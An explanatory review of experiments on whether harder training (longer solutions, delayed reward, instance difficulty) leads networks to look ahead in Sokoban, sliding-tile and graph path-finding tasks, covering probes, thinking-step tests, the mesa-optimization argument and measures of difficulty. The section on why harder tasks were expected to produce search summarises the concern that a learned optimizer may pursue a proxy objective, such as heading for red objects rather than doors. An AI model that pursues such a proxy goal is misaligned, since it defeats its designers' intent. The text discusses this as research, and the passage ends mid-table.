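# Does harder training make networks look ahead? Experiments on solution length, delayed reward and difficulty in puzzle tasks

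## The puzzles, the agents and what counts as looking ahead

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Trained networks can solve puzzles that require considerable forethought from people, but it is often unclear how. A network may use look-ahead, which means choosing a move by working out what later moves would lead to, either in its internal computation or in an outside workspace such as written text. It may instead use a rule based only on the current position.

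To test whether harder training pushes a network towards look-ahead, an experiment could train a network of the same size and layout twice on one kind of puzzle and measure whether it looks ahead each time. The second run would differ in only one way: longer solutions, a more delayed reward, or puzzles that a given solver fails on more often. A harder task may make look-ahead more useful, because simple rules fail on it more often. It may also make look-ahead harder for training to find, because a network that solves no puzzles early in training has little to learn from. If the network trained on the harder task doesn't look ahead, the reason could be either that look-ahead wasn't useful enough or that training failed to find it.

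### Learning from reward

Most of the box-pushing networks in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the network) interacts with an environment (the puzzle). At each time step the agent receives the current state, such as the layout of the board, and picks an action, such as a step to the left. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. One run from the opening position to the end is an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and a network's policy usually assigns a probability to each possible action.

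Reward measures only the latest step, so the agent needs some way to take account of what comes later. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, use the standard one. They define the return from time *t* as

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

where R_t is the reward at time *t* and γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set γ to 0.97. At that setting a reward of 10 that arrives thirty steps from now counts for about 4, and one that arrives a hundred steps from now for about half a point.

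Besides its policy, the network of Guez and colleagues outputs a value estimate, which predicts the return from the current state. Training compares this estimate with the return that follows an action. If the return is higher than the estimate, the update makes that action more probable in similar situations, and if it is lower, less probable. Nothing in this procedure identifies the right move or refers to planning. The method is "model-free", meaning that the agent has no separate simulator of the game to use. If such a network looks ahead, it must do so through the weights it learned in training.

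In imitation learning, the network trains on worked solutions. The data pair each position with the move an expert made there, and training pushes the network to give the same move. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as a weaker form of this supervision, since the learner receives a single number instead of an explicit target. The difference matters a great deal for hard puzzles. An imitating network can learn from every position, including positions in puzzles it could never have solved alone, while a network trained on reward learns the value of solving a puzzle only if it sometimes solves one. However, an imitating network can learn an expert's moves without the reasoning that produced them.

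### Three kinds of puzzle

Sokoban is a Japanese video game from the early 1980s about a warehouse keeper. The player moves up, down, left or right on a grid of floor and wall, and wins by getting every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull boxes or push two at once. Most experiments use Boxoban, a public set of levels that Guez and colleagues released. Each level has four boxes on a 10×10 grid whose outermost squares are all wall.

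The ban on pulling is what makes the game treacherous. In the usual text notation, which *AI in Game Playing* (2018) sets out, `#` is a wall, `$` a box, `.` a target and `@` the player:

```
######
#    #
# $@ #
# .  #
######
```

The solution takes three moves: up, left, and then down, which pushes the box onto the target. If the player steps left first instead, the box slides against the left-hand wall. To push it back, the player would have to stand inside that wall, so the box can now move only up and down its column, and the target is in the next column. After this one move the puzzle can't be solved, although the player can keep moving until time runs out. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) lists this trap alongside the more obvious one, a box in a corner, which cannot move at all.

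In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.01 for every step. An episode stops after about 120 steps. The median solution for the training levels in Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, is thirty moves long, and a solution of that length earns 13.7 before discounting. Taufeeque and colleagues give the step penalty as 0.1, which would reduce the total to 11. The reward for each box also makes it attractive to place a box early, even where it will block the way for the others.

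Sliding-tile puzzles have no such traps. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a 3×3 frame with one gap, and the 15-puzzle has fifteen tiles in a 4×4 frame. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the numbers in order. Sliding the tile back restores the earlier position, so a mistake adds moves but never makes the puzzle unsolvable. *PACE* (2026) also draws this contrast with Sokoban. Sliding-tile puzzles are hard because their solutions can be long. Even with perfect play, an 8-puzzle can need up to 31 moves and a 15-puzzle up to 80.

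The last kind of task is finding a path in a graph, a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. The network receives the list of edges, a start and a target, and must name the nodes along a route. A maze is the same task with squares for nodes. Researchers can arrange a graph so that nothing near the start reveals the route. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of planning inside language models, uses a star-shaped graph, in which several chains of equal length run out from the start and the target is at the end of one. With five chains, a guess at the first step is right one time in five. Every later step is forced, so only the first is difficult. To work it out, the network has to connect the target with the start along the full length of the chain before it gives any answer. The study trains its models to predict the next item in a text, rather than with reinforcement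 learning, which would usually let them write out intermediate steps and so make it hard to keep the planning inside the network.

### The same move for different reasons

A reactive procedure for playing Sokoban has a single rule, which is to make any push that would bring a box nearer to a target. A look-ahead procedure instead simulates each legal move, continues from every resulting position, and stops when some sequence puts the box on the target. It then plays the first move of the shortest sequence it found. Both procedures are given the two boards below, which are identical except that the right-hand one has two extra squares of wall.

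```
#######      #######
#     #      #  #  #
#@$  .#      #@$ #.#
#     #      #     #
#     #      #     #
#######      #######
```

On the left-hand board, both procedures push right, the rule because the push cuts the distance to the target from three squares to two, and the look-ahead procedure because it has found that three pushes to the right finish the puzzle. An observer who sees only these moves cannot tell the procedures apart.

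On the right-hand board the rule pushes right again, for the same reason as before, and loses. The box is now stuck, because the walls above it and to its right block those directions and fill the squares where the player would have to stand to push it down or left. The look-ahead procedure starts by walking up. In eleven moves, it walks around to the square above the box, pushes it down once, pushes it right three times along the lower row, and pushes it up once onto the target.

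Adding a ban on pushing boxes into corners would let the rule avoid this trap, but it still would not find the way round. With enough such patches, a reactive player could match the look-ahead player on any finite collection of boards, so a high score on familiar puzzles is weak evidence that a player looks ahead.

### Plan, search, heuristic, shortcut

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They say a network represents its plan causally if a simple model can predict the network's future actions from its activations (the numbers its units compute as it runs) and changing those activations changes the actions to match. The stronger claim that a network searches means that it generates several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A network that drafts a single route and repairs it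 when the route runs into a wall has a plan and looks ahead, but does not search in this sense.

Bush and colleagues define planning differently. They say an agent plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and these plans influence what it does. Older definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit model of the environment for the agent to consult, but Bush and colleagues accept any means of predicting consequences.

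Researchers have already reached different conclusions about the same network design because they defined looking ahead differently. Bush and colleagues say its planning resembles a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that it does not search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the weights, found that rival routes inhibit each other until the stronger one wins. That looks closer to search, though it is debatable whether a route's strength amounts to an evaluation of its outcome.

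A heuristic is a quick rule for judging a position or a move. Many are sound. In sliding tiles, a common one adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its proper place. The sum never exceeds the number of moves still needed, so certain search programs can use it and still guarantee the shortest solution. A network that uses heuristics may therefore also be searching, and Taufeeque and colleagues explicitly allow that a network might use them to evaluate its plans.

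*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. In a puzzle, a shortcut relies on a cue in the training instances and fails when that cue is absent. The rule "push the box nearer" is a shortcut for a network that has trained only on open boards. The same measure of distance could be a good heuristic inside a search on the walled board, because the search would reveal that the nearer square is a trap. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the training instances and on what else the network does with the rule.

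### Three ways to measure it

Guez and colleagues judged their agents by behaviour, looking for success in new situations, learning from little data and benefit from extra computation time. They declined to define planning by its inner workings, asking whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. Bush and colleagues reply that other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour, and they look inside the network. The experiments on harder training draw on both approaches.

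The test of thinking time suits recurrent networks, which carry activations from one time step to the next. The experimenter adds "thinking steps" by showing the network the opening position several times and blocking its moves, so that it keeps computing on an unchanged board. Guez and colleagues gave networks up to ten thinking steps and measured the change in levels solved. Their main design gained about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, and a plainer recurrent network gained nothing. A gain shows that more computation on the same position improves decisions, as one would expect if the network were forming a plan, but it doesn't show what the computation is. If a network's layers mostly connect neighbouring squares, even a reactive rule might need several rounds of computation before information about a distant wall reaches the box. A network that gains nothing may still be looking ahead.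 It may finish within the ordinary time for a move, or it may have learned to make extra time for itself. Taufeeque and colleagues found their network walking in small circles early in a level, and six forced thinking steps removed about three quarters of those early loops. So if thinking steps help less after a change in training, the network is not necessarily looking ahead less.

A second measurement is success on instances harder than any in training, such as those with more boxes, larger boards or longer paths. Guez and colleagues trained on four boxes and tested on up to seven. Success rules out memorised solutions and any shortcut whose cue is missing from the new instances. But extra boxes may leave the cue intact if the player can still deal with them one at a time by the same greedy rule, and a sound heuristic may work at any size without look-ahead. Failure is also ambiguous, because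 a network can have the right procedure but lack the capacity to carry it out on a harder instance. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every one up to 15×15 and none from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it got.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one particular fact from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Their smallest probe used only the 32 activations belonging to that square in one layer. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, because even a purely reactive player's future moves follow from the position. A powerful enough probe could therefore predict them even if the network contained no plan. If a small probe does far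 better on the activations than on the board, that is evidence that the network has already computed information about the future moves.

To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, experimenters edit the activations. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the patterns their probes associated with the long route to the agent's activations and checked whether the agent then took that route, using random patterns as a control. An accurate probe does not guarantee that such edits will work. In the experiments of Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe for the agent's own future direction scored 72 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, but edits based on it changed the agent's move as intended only 7% of the time on average. For the direction of the boxes, the probe scored 86 and the edits worked 49% of the time. *Latent Planning Emerges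 with Scale* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models, in which decoding a future word from the activations is not enough and the representation must also cause the model to produce the words leading up to it.

Probes with successful edits give the strongest evidence of the three for a plan that guides behaviour. They give much weaker evidence of how the network arrived at the plan, since it could in principle recall a whole route from a familiar pattern without comparing it with any other. Bush and colleagues' evidence that their agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from watching decoded routes change from one moment to the next, and they call it qualitative. A negative result is weaker still, because a probe finds only what the experimenter thought to look for. When Bush and colleagues probed the same agent for its actions one to ten steps ahead, the probes beat the baseline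 only slightly. The agent kept its plan as a map of the board, with a direction for each square, rather than as a list of moves. If they had run only the first probes, they might have concluded that it had no plan.

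## Why harder tasks were expected to produce search

Before most experiments on planning in trained networks were run, researchers had a theoretical reason to expect that demanding tasks would produce planning. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning a system that searches for actions or plans that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is also an optimizer, since it searches for weights that earn a high reward. They call a network of this kind a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because it is one level below the training process that produced it.

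### The argument from variety and simplicity

Hubinger and colleagues measure in bits how much selection it takes to find a policy that plays well. Each bit halves the set of candidate policies, so if one policy in 1,024 is good enough, finding it takes ten bits.

Training can tune a network's weights until it has a good ready-made response to each position. Alternatively, the network can work out part of its response during play, by comparing possible actions. Tic-tac-toe does not require this comparison, because simple rules give perfect play. Chess and Go have far too many positions for such rules, and the best programs of 2019 combined a trained network with a hand-written tree search, which explores the branching continuations from the current position.

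A small model in the paper makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose a task has N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits of selection in total. Building a network that can do x bits of selection for itself uses up f(x) of them, and training divides the rest among the instances. Each instance then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. The x isn't divided by N, because the network can apply its whole search ability to whichever instance it faces. Say that P is 1,000 and that each bit of search ability costs 50 bits of training. With 10 instances, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while spending everything on search gives only 20. With 100 instances, tuning gives 10 bits each and search still gives 20. In general, an extra bit of search ability is worth its price as long as it costs fewer than N bits, so search becomes more attractive as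 the task becomes more varied.

Hubinger and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing from simplicity. Training tends to favour simple policies, partly because a network has limited capacity and partly because networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty on complicated ones. A search procedure is simpler than the many stored responses it can replace. In their example, a network trains on a single long maze. A list of every turn gets longer as the maze grows, but a program that finds a way through any maze stays the same length. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, a network trained on only that maze might learn to solve all mazes.

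Neither version of the argument is exactly about difficulty. N measures variety, so thousands of different easy puzzles could favour search more than a handful of very hard ones. Solution length matters in the maze example because longer solutions take more room to store. Longer solutions usually add variety too, since five two-way turns allow 32 routes and twenty allow about a million. But lengthening solutions only by stretching a corridor adds moves without adding decisions, so the argument gives little reason to expect more search from it.

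### Counterweights, and why the question mattered

Hubinger and colleagues didn't expect search to appear wherever it would be useful. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which should improve the score, so it can reach a searching network only through a series of intermediate networks that mostly get better. Such a series may be hard to find, because much of a search procedure may have to be in place before any of it helps. A Sokoban network that can simulate pushes but can't judge the resulting positions gains nothing from simulating them.

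Limits on computation time also make networks less likely to learn to search. Training that penalizes slow networks favours heuristics worked out in advance. Even without such a penalty, a network that must answer after a fixed number of steps has little time to search. Recurrent networks are more likely to learn search because they can store intermediate results and continue at the next time step. Larger networks are also more likely to learn it because they can represent more procedures, including searches. Adding a hand-written search program should make learned search less likely, since the network then has less need to search for itself.

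Researchers asked this question out of concern for safety. A network that searches needs an objective to search with, and training doesn't set that objective directly, because it scores only what the network does. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. They call a time penalty a "double-edged sword" because it makes search less likely but, if search appears anyway, favours an objective that takes little computation over the intended one.

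### Objections from the forums

The simplicity premise drew the sharpest criticism. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) pointed out that a short program can take a very long time to run. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is limited. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, works with a fixed amount of computation and memory, and whatever the network uses for search is unavailable for better heuristics. Vendrov allowed an exception for tasks such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to use.

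johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replied that the critics were picturing search as listing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones. Efficient search breaks a problem into smaller problems and uses heuristics to decide which to work on. It can even generate the heuristics, by ignoring some of the constraints for a while. Without its walls, a maze has a straight line as its shortest route, and the length of that line is a useful guide to which branch to try first. Because the smaller problems resemble the original one, a single procedure can handle them all. Vendrov accepted in a comment to johnswentworth that this made efficient inner search considerably more likely, but thought that the point about reuse applied only to recurrent networks. Vendrov also maintained that the simplicity argument was wrong, since common training methods favour small weights rather than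 short programs.

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, are severely limited in how they can reuse computation. *Searching for Search* (2022) notes that the number of consecutive steps has a hard cap, because information passes only once through a fixed stack of layers. If a search has to evaluate positions at five successive stages, training must build the evaluator separately for each stage. A procedure that is short as a computer program may therefore take up a lot of room in the network.

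Commenters on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum version of the original argument, questioned the model with N instances. One doubted that f(x), the amount of training needed to produce search ability, is the same for every task, because good search depends on knowing the structure of the problem. An author replied that f(x) only has to be roughly independent of the task. Another commenter observed that different tasks often don't need completely different policies. This seems right for Sokoban, where the rule against pushing a box into a corner that isn't a target holds on every level, so the network has to learn it once rather than N times.

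In the same discussion, a critic argued that a large enough network with enough training could play chess well using only a bundle of heuristics, and cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that is still strong without its tree search. One of the paper's authors put that reduced version at about International Master level, well short of the full program, and suspected that its network was already doing some search. Someone else proposed a game designed to defeat heuristics. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and a hash function scrambles the string after each turn. The first player wins if the scrambled string begins with a binary 1 after ten turns. The current string gives no clue to the better letter, so a player has to compute where each choice leads. The critic conceded this case and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them. Among the puzzles in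 this literature, Sokoban has many regularities that heuristics can use, while a star-shaped graph is closer to the hash game because nothing near the start reveals the route.

Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, expected networks to learn a messy stack of heuristics with fragments of search, like a chess grandmaster who has one second per move. They predicted that maze-solving networks would not apply one procedure repeatedly, but said they would need to reconsider this for more recurrent designs. If they are right, harder training may change how much a network looks ahead without producing a clean search algorithm that researchers could find.

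### Incentive and learnability

These objections mostly concern whether the benefits of search outweigh its drawbacks. A simple maze shows why that is only part of the question. An agent must pass d forks, each with two branches, and earns a reward only if it reaches the exit. One wrong turn ends the episode. At every fork, a local cue, such as a wider passage, marks the correct branch 90% of the time, independently of the other forks. An agent that follows the cue succeeds with probability 0.9^d, one that chooses at random succeeds with probability 2^−d, and one that looks ahead without error always succeeds.

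| Forks (d) | Success with the cue | Advantage of exact look-ahead | Average attempts per success at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 points | 2 |
| 5 | 59% | 41 points | 32 |
| 10 | 35% | 65 points | 1,024 |
| 20 | 12% | 88 points | 1,048,576 |

The incentive for look-ahead is the extra reward an agent would earn if it could look ahead, and it grows with every fork. But extra forks also reduce learnability, making it harder for training to produce look-ahead from the initial network. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so with twenty forks it needs about a million attempts, on average, to earn its first reward. Until then, no reward signal distinguishes good turns from bad ones.

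An agent that has found the cue does much better, reaching the exit in about one episode in eight even with twenty forks, but it may still have trouble improving further. If a little look-ahead raises its accuracy at each fork from 90% to 91%, its success rate rises by 3.4 percentage points with five forks, 4.1 with ten, 3.0 with twenty and only 0.4 with fifty. The gain from perfect look-ahead keeps growing with the number of forks, but the gain from this small step peaks at around ten forks and then shrinks. Hubinger and colleagues had this obstacle in mind when they asked whether training could reach a searching network through gradual improvements.

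Evolutionary theory has a close parallel in a model by Hinton and Nowlan, which *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) retells in simplified form. Each organism inherits a string of twenty binary digits, and only one string out of about a million brings success. Mutation and selection alone are unlikely ever to find it. If organisms can also learn during their lifetimes, the successful string is no more valuable than before, but those born closer to it do better, so selection can work towards it gradually.

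*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a similar limit for transformers that write out their steps and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. Training teaches the network to trace a path through a graph node by node if enough of the training examples are short, but without short examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow.

In the model with N instances, harder training can raise N, which favours search, but it can also raise f(x), the amount of training needed to find a network that searches. In the earlier example with 100 instances, search was better than tuning when each bit of search required 50 bits of training. If each bit required 200, training could produce only 5 bits of search, and tuning would again be better, at 10 bits per instance.

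### Three predictions for harder training

Harder training could lead to more look-ahead, but only if heuristics fail on the harder puzzles, the network can compute the answer, and reward arrives often enough to learn from. The best evidence would come from training two identical networks, one on harder puzzles than the other, and testing both on the same new puzzles with misleading cues. The network trained on harder puzzles should solve more of the new puzzles, and probes and edits should reveal that it plans further ahead.

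Training could instead produce a shortcut if the puzzles require more computation than the network can perform. If its layers let it trace routes through at most ten forks, its best strategy in a maze with twenty is to follow the cue for the first ten and look ahead for the rest, which succeeds 35% of the time. Much of its training then goes into learning to use the cue. Theorists have since proved that something similar happens when networks judge whether two points in a graph are connected. The maze network would do better than chance in training but fail once the cue points the wrong way. Adding layers, or removing the puzzles that are too long, should restore look-ahead.

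Finally, the network may learn nothing because it never receives a reward. Its success rate would stay at the level of random play, with no sign that it had learned even the cue. More layers wouldn't help, but shorter puzzles, rewards along the way or an expert's solutions should let the same network learn. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) finds this pattern in a mathematical model of an agent that learns to intercept a target. The agent may need easier versions of the task to learn at all when informative rewards are rare, but these versions help only slightly when such rewards are frequent.

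All three predictions could hold for the same kind of puzzle at different levels of difficulty. In the fork maze, going from two forks to eight might encourage look-ahead, and going from eight to twenty might make it too difficult for the network. An experiment that compares only two levels could therefore show that harder training helps or hurts, depending on which levels it compares.

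## Solution length, required look-ahead and difficulty are different quantities

Adding forks to a maze makes the solution longer, delays the reward and makes a random player less likely to reach the exit. "Harder" can mean that the solution is longer, that choosing the next move takes more look-ahead, or that some solver fails more often. In experiments on real puzzles, too, changing one of these usually changes the others.

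### Definitions, and puzzles that separate them

Solution length is the number of moves in the shortest solution. Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, calls this the depth of a problem and measures the amount of searching separately, by counting the positions a program expands.

Required look-ahead is the number of moves ahead a player must examine to choose the right next move, given a stated way of judging positions. A move is right if it begins a shortest solution. The way of judging is part of the definition because a player that knew the exact distance to the goal from every position would never need to look more than one move ahead, while one that can recognise only a finished puzzle may have to look all the way to the end. Required look-ahead can also change from one position to the next, so a puzzle's required look-ahead is the largest value along its solution.

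Instance difficulty is how often a specified solver fails on a single puzzle or how much it has to search.

A maze that consists of one winding corridor can have a solution of any length, but it needs no look-ahead, because a player that never turns back will always solve it. It can still be difficult for a particular solver. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on Sokoban levels that are straight corridors of 5 to 100 squares, with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box in between, so the only useful move is forward. The accuracy of all three models fell once the solution passed about 25 moves.

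Monti and colleagues' experiments point to miscounting, though their abstract suggests that this is a limit on forward planning. When one model, GPT-5-mini, described each corridor to a conventional planning program that worked out the moves, accuracy improved only modestly. The descriptions contained syntax errors in just 7 of 320 runs, but many descriptions gave the wrong corridor length. Infrequent slips are enough to produce a steep decline, because a model that slips with probability p on each move completes ℓ moves with probability (1 − p)^ℓ. At a slip rate of 2%, it would finish 60% of 25-move corridors and 13% of 100-move ones.

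In a star-shaped graph, by contrast, a single choice needs a lot of look-ahead. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, define the look-ahead of a path-finding problem as

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

where P is the path from the start to the target and the Sᵢ are the other paths out of the start, which do not meet P again. A player can identify the right branch by following it to the target or by following every other branch until it ends, and L is the shorter of the two. If every chain in a star has ten steps, L is 10 at the centre, and after that the player has no more choices to make. If the false chains end after two steps, L is only 2, although the target is still ten steps away.

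This matters when researchers generate graphs at random. Saparov and colleagues found that L is typically 1 or 2 in such graphs and that larger values become exponentially rarer. They therefore built a "balanced" set in which every value of L is equally common and the input size stays the same. L also determines how many layers a network needs if it must choose in one pass. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a transformer with k layers (k ≥ 3) can examine what is reachable within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, or nine steps for six layers. A forced chain of any length doesn't need this depth if the network outputs one node at a time.

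Sokoban adds moves the player cannot undo, such as the push against the left-hand wall that ruins the three-move level shown earlier. In that level, a player that recognises only finished puzzles must look three moves ahead to find the solution. A player with a rule for spotting stuck boxes can reject the bad push after looking one move ahead, though it may still need to look further to choose among the safe moves.

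### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use random play to judge positions. From each position, a program plays to the end many times, choosing every move at random, and averages the total reward.

Suppose that going left earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right leads to five forks with two branches each, and taking the correct branch at all five earns 10. Random play after a step to the right earns 10/32 on average, or about 0.3, so a player that looks one move ahead wrongly goes left. Looking two moves ahead, to both branches of the first fork, raises the best average to 10/16, which is still less than 1. Looking three moves ahead raises it to 10/8, and the player goes right. The solution is six moves long, but the required look-ahead is three. If the final reward were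 40 instead of 10, looking one move ahead would be enough, even though the puzzle would otherwise be the same.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called GORP, for "Greedy Over Random Policy". In an environment with A actions and episodes of T steps, GORP tries every sequence of k actions from the opening position and follows each with random play, m times over. It picks the sequence with the highest average reward and permanently fixes that sequence's first action. Then it does the same for the second action, and so on to the end. Altogether this takes

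T² · A^k · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

steps in the environment. For each k, let m_k be the smallest number of random plays with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time, or infinity if no number is enough. The effective horizon is

H = min over k of H_k, where H_k = k + log_A m_k

With four actions, 16 random plays per sequence add as much to H as two more moves of exhaustive look-ahead. H therefore combines two quantities. The smallest workable k is the look-ahead required when random play is used to evaluate each sequence, and log_A m_k reflects how many random plays a reliable evaluation takes.

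Required look-ahead and H can differ greatly. If a single sequence of T actions earns a reward and all others earn nothing, a look-ahead of one move is enough in principle, because only the correct first action can lead to a reward. But random play after that action completes the sequence only about once in A^(T−1) attempts, so H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns an immediate reward, H is close to 1, apart from a term that grows slowly with T. H stays the same if those rewards all arrive at the end of the episode, because the random plays run to the end and include them. Under this measure, delaying a reward makes a task harder only if it also makes the reward rarer or less informative.

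To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues tabulated every position in 155 deterministic environments, taken from Atari games, the Procgen game collection and the small MiniGrid grid worlds. They trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps on each. In 104 of the environments, an agent could play optimally by looking one move ahead and picking the move that scored best on average when followed by random play. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 (77%) and in 15 of the other 51 (29%).

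The number of training steps predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. For a bound based only on T and A, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.15. H also predicted whether an algorithm would succeed at all with 86% accuracy. For PPO, always predicting success would be right only 61% of the time. The improvement is smaller for DQN, where always predicting success would be right 75% of the time and two older measures reached 85%.

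Deep reinforcement learning did best on tasks that required the least look-ahead, which is another reason not to take a high score as evidence that a network looks ahead.

The effective horizon also leaves out much of what makes a puzzle set hard. Each of the 155 environments has a fixed starting position, so an agent can memorise a sequence of actions. A network that trains on Boxoban sees many different levels and has to generalise, and Laidlaw and colleagues say their measure does not capture generalisation. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), a follow-up, extends the definition to environments where the same action can have different results.

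### Measures of difficulty

Solution length is a poor guide to the size of a sliding-tile puzzle. The 15-puzzle has about 10 trillion reachable positions, 58 million times as many as the 8-puzzle's 181,440, but its longest optimal solution is only 80 moves, compared with 31 for the 8-puzzle.

Search effort is a more direct measure, and A* is the standard algorithm for measuring it. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet expanded. Expanding a position means generating every position one move away. A* scores each position on the list by adding the number of moves made so far to a heuristic's estimate of the moves remaining, then expands the one with the lowest total. It would expand a position with 14 moves made and 14 estimated before one with 10 made and 20 estimated. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first solution A* selects is a shortest one. With a perfect heuristic,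 A* would expand few positions outside the solution, and with no heuristic it would expand nearly every position closer to the start than the goal is. The number of positions expanded therefore depends on how inaccurate the heuristic is for a particular puzzle as well as on the length of the solution.

Difficulty also depends on the computer. Korf tested A* on 100 random 15-puzzles, whose solutions averaged 53 moves. A* ran out of memory on every one after storing about 30,000 positions. IDA*, a variant that saves memory by repeating a depth-first search with a rising limit on the total of moves made and estimated moves remaining, solved them all in a median time of 30 minutes.

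*The Fifteen Puzzle* (2023) compares IDA* with a newer program that combines three heuristics into one and does not always find the shortest solution. The table shows how many positions each program generated on five of the puzzles.

| First four tiles | Shortest solution | IDA* | Newer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 14, 9, 11 | 46 moves | 88,588 | 9,539 |
| 7, 11, 8, 3 | 46 moves | 385,369 | 2,279 |
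| 3, 6, 5, 2 | 46 moves | 1,051,213 | 31,505 |
| 14, 1, 8, 15 | 53 moves | 31,152,542 | 154,271 |
| 7, 3, 14, 13 | 54 moves | 15,062,608 | 58,077 |

IDA* did twelve times as much work on the hardest of the three puzzles with 46-move solutions as on the easiest. It did half as much work on the 54-move puzzle as on the 53-move one. The easiest puzzle also differs between the two programs. Puzzles with longer solutions tend to take more work, but sorting puzzles by solution length only roughly sorts them by work, and the order by work changes with the solver.

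Sokoban researchers often measure difficulty by the number of boxes instead. On an open board with 64 inner squares, one box and a player can stand in 4,032 arrangements, and four identical boxes and a player in about 38 million. Feng, Gomes and Selman (2022), in *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks*, describe difficulty as growing exponentially with the number of boxes. This is reasonable as a general tendency, but a level with four boxes that are each one push from a target is easy, and may be easier than a level with one box behind an awkward wall.

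Researchers can also define a hard level as one that a reference network fails to solve, as Guez and colleagues did when they filtered the harder Boxoban sets. This definition measures difficulty for networks rather than for search programs, which is close to what an experimenter wants to know. But it selects for every weakness of the reference network, so a level may be in the hard set because it needs long look-ahead or because it contains a pattern of walls that was rare in training.

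### Heavy-tailed search costs

Even for one solver and one puzzle, difficulty may not be a single number. Feng and colleagues collected 10,871 Sokoban levels designed by people, averaging about 20 boxes each. Their search program resembles A*, but one neural network estimates the remaining distance and another suggests moves. They randomly switched off some of the networks' units so that the outputs varied slightly from run to run. They ran the program 200 times on each level in their sample and stopped any run that expanded 300,000 positions.

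On most levels in the training set, the spread of run lengths was unremarkable. On some, almost every run was short but a few were so long that they dominated the average (a right heavy tail). On others, more than 90% of runs failed and a lucky few finished quickly (a left heavy tail). Left heavy tails were more common among 137 especially hard levels, which a specialised Sokoban program had failed to solve in two hours.

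Feng and colleagues explain this by a small number of critical positions. At most points in a search, the networks either chose correctly or led the program into a dead end of fewer than five positions. At a critical position, a wrong choice leads into an enormous region with no nearby solution. If a level has five critical positions and the program chooses correctly at each with probability 1/2, only one run in 32 makes no wrong choice. If such a run takes 1,000 expansions, a single search with a budget of 300,000 will usually fail, but 300 fresh searches of 1,000 expansions each will almost certainly include a success. How the experimenter divides the budget can make the same level look nearly impossible or fairly easy.

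Labels based on one attempt are therefore unreliable. If a network has an even chance of solving each level, it will fail about half of them on the first attempt, and those will be labelled hard. It will then solve about half of the hard levels on a second attempt, so it may seem to have improved even though it had no further training. Repeating each attempt and recording the share of failures reduces this problem.

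The critical positions also show that solution length and required look-ahead are different quantities in large, realistic levels. Most solutions to these levels take hundreds or thousands of moves, but only a few positions along the way need extensive search.

### Confounds, and a matched pair

An experimenter who trains one network on short solutions and another on long ones usually changes several other things as well.

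| What else changes with longer solutions | Why it matters | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
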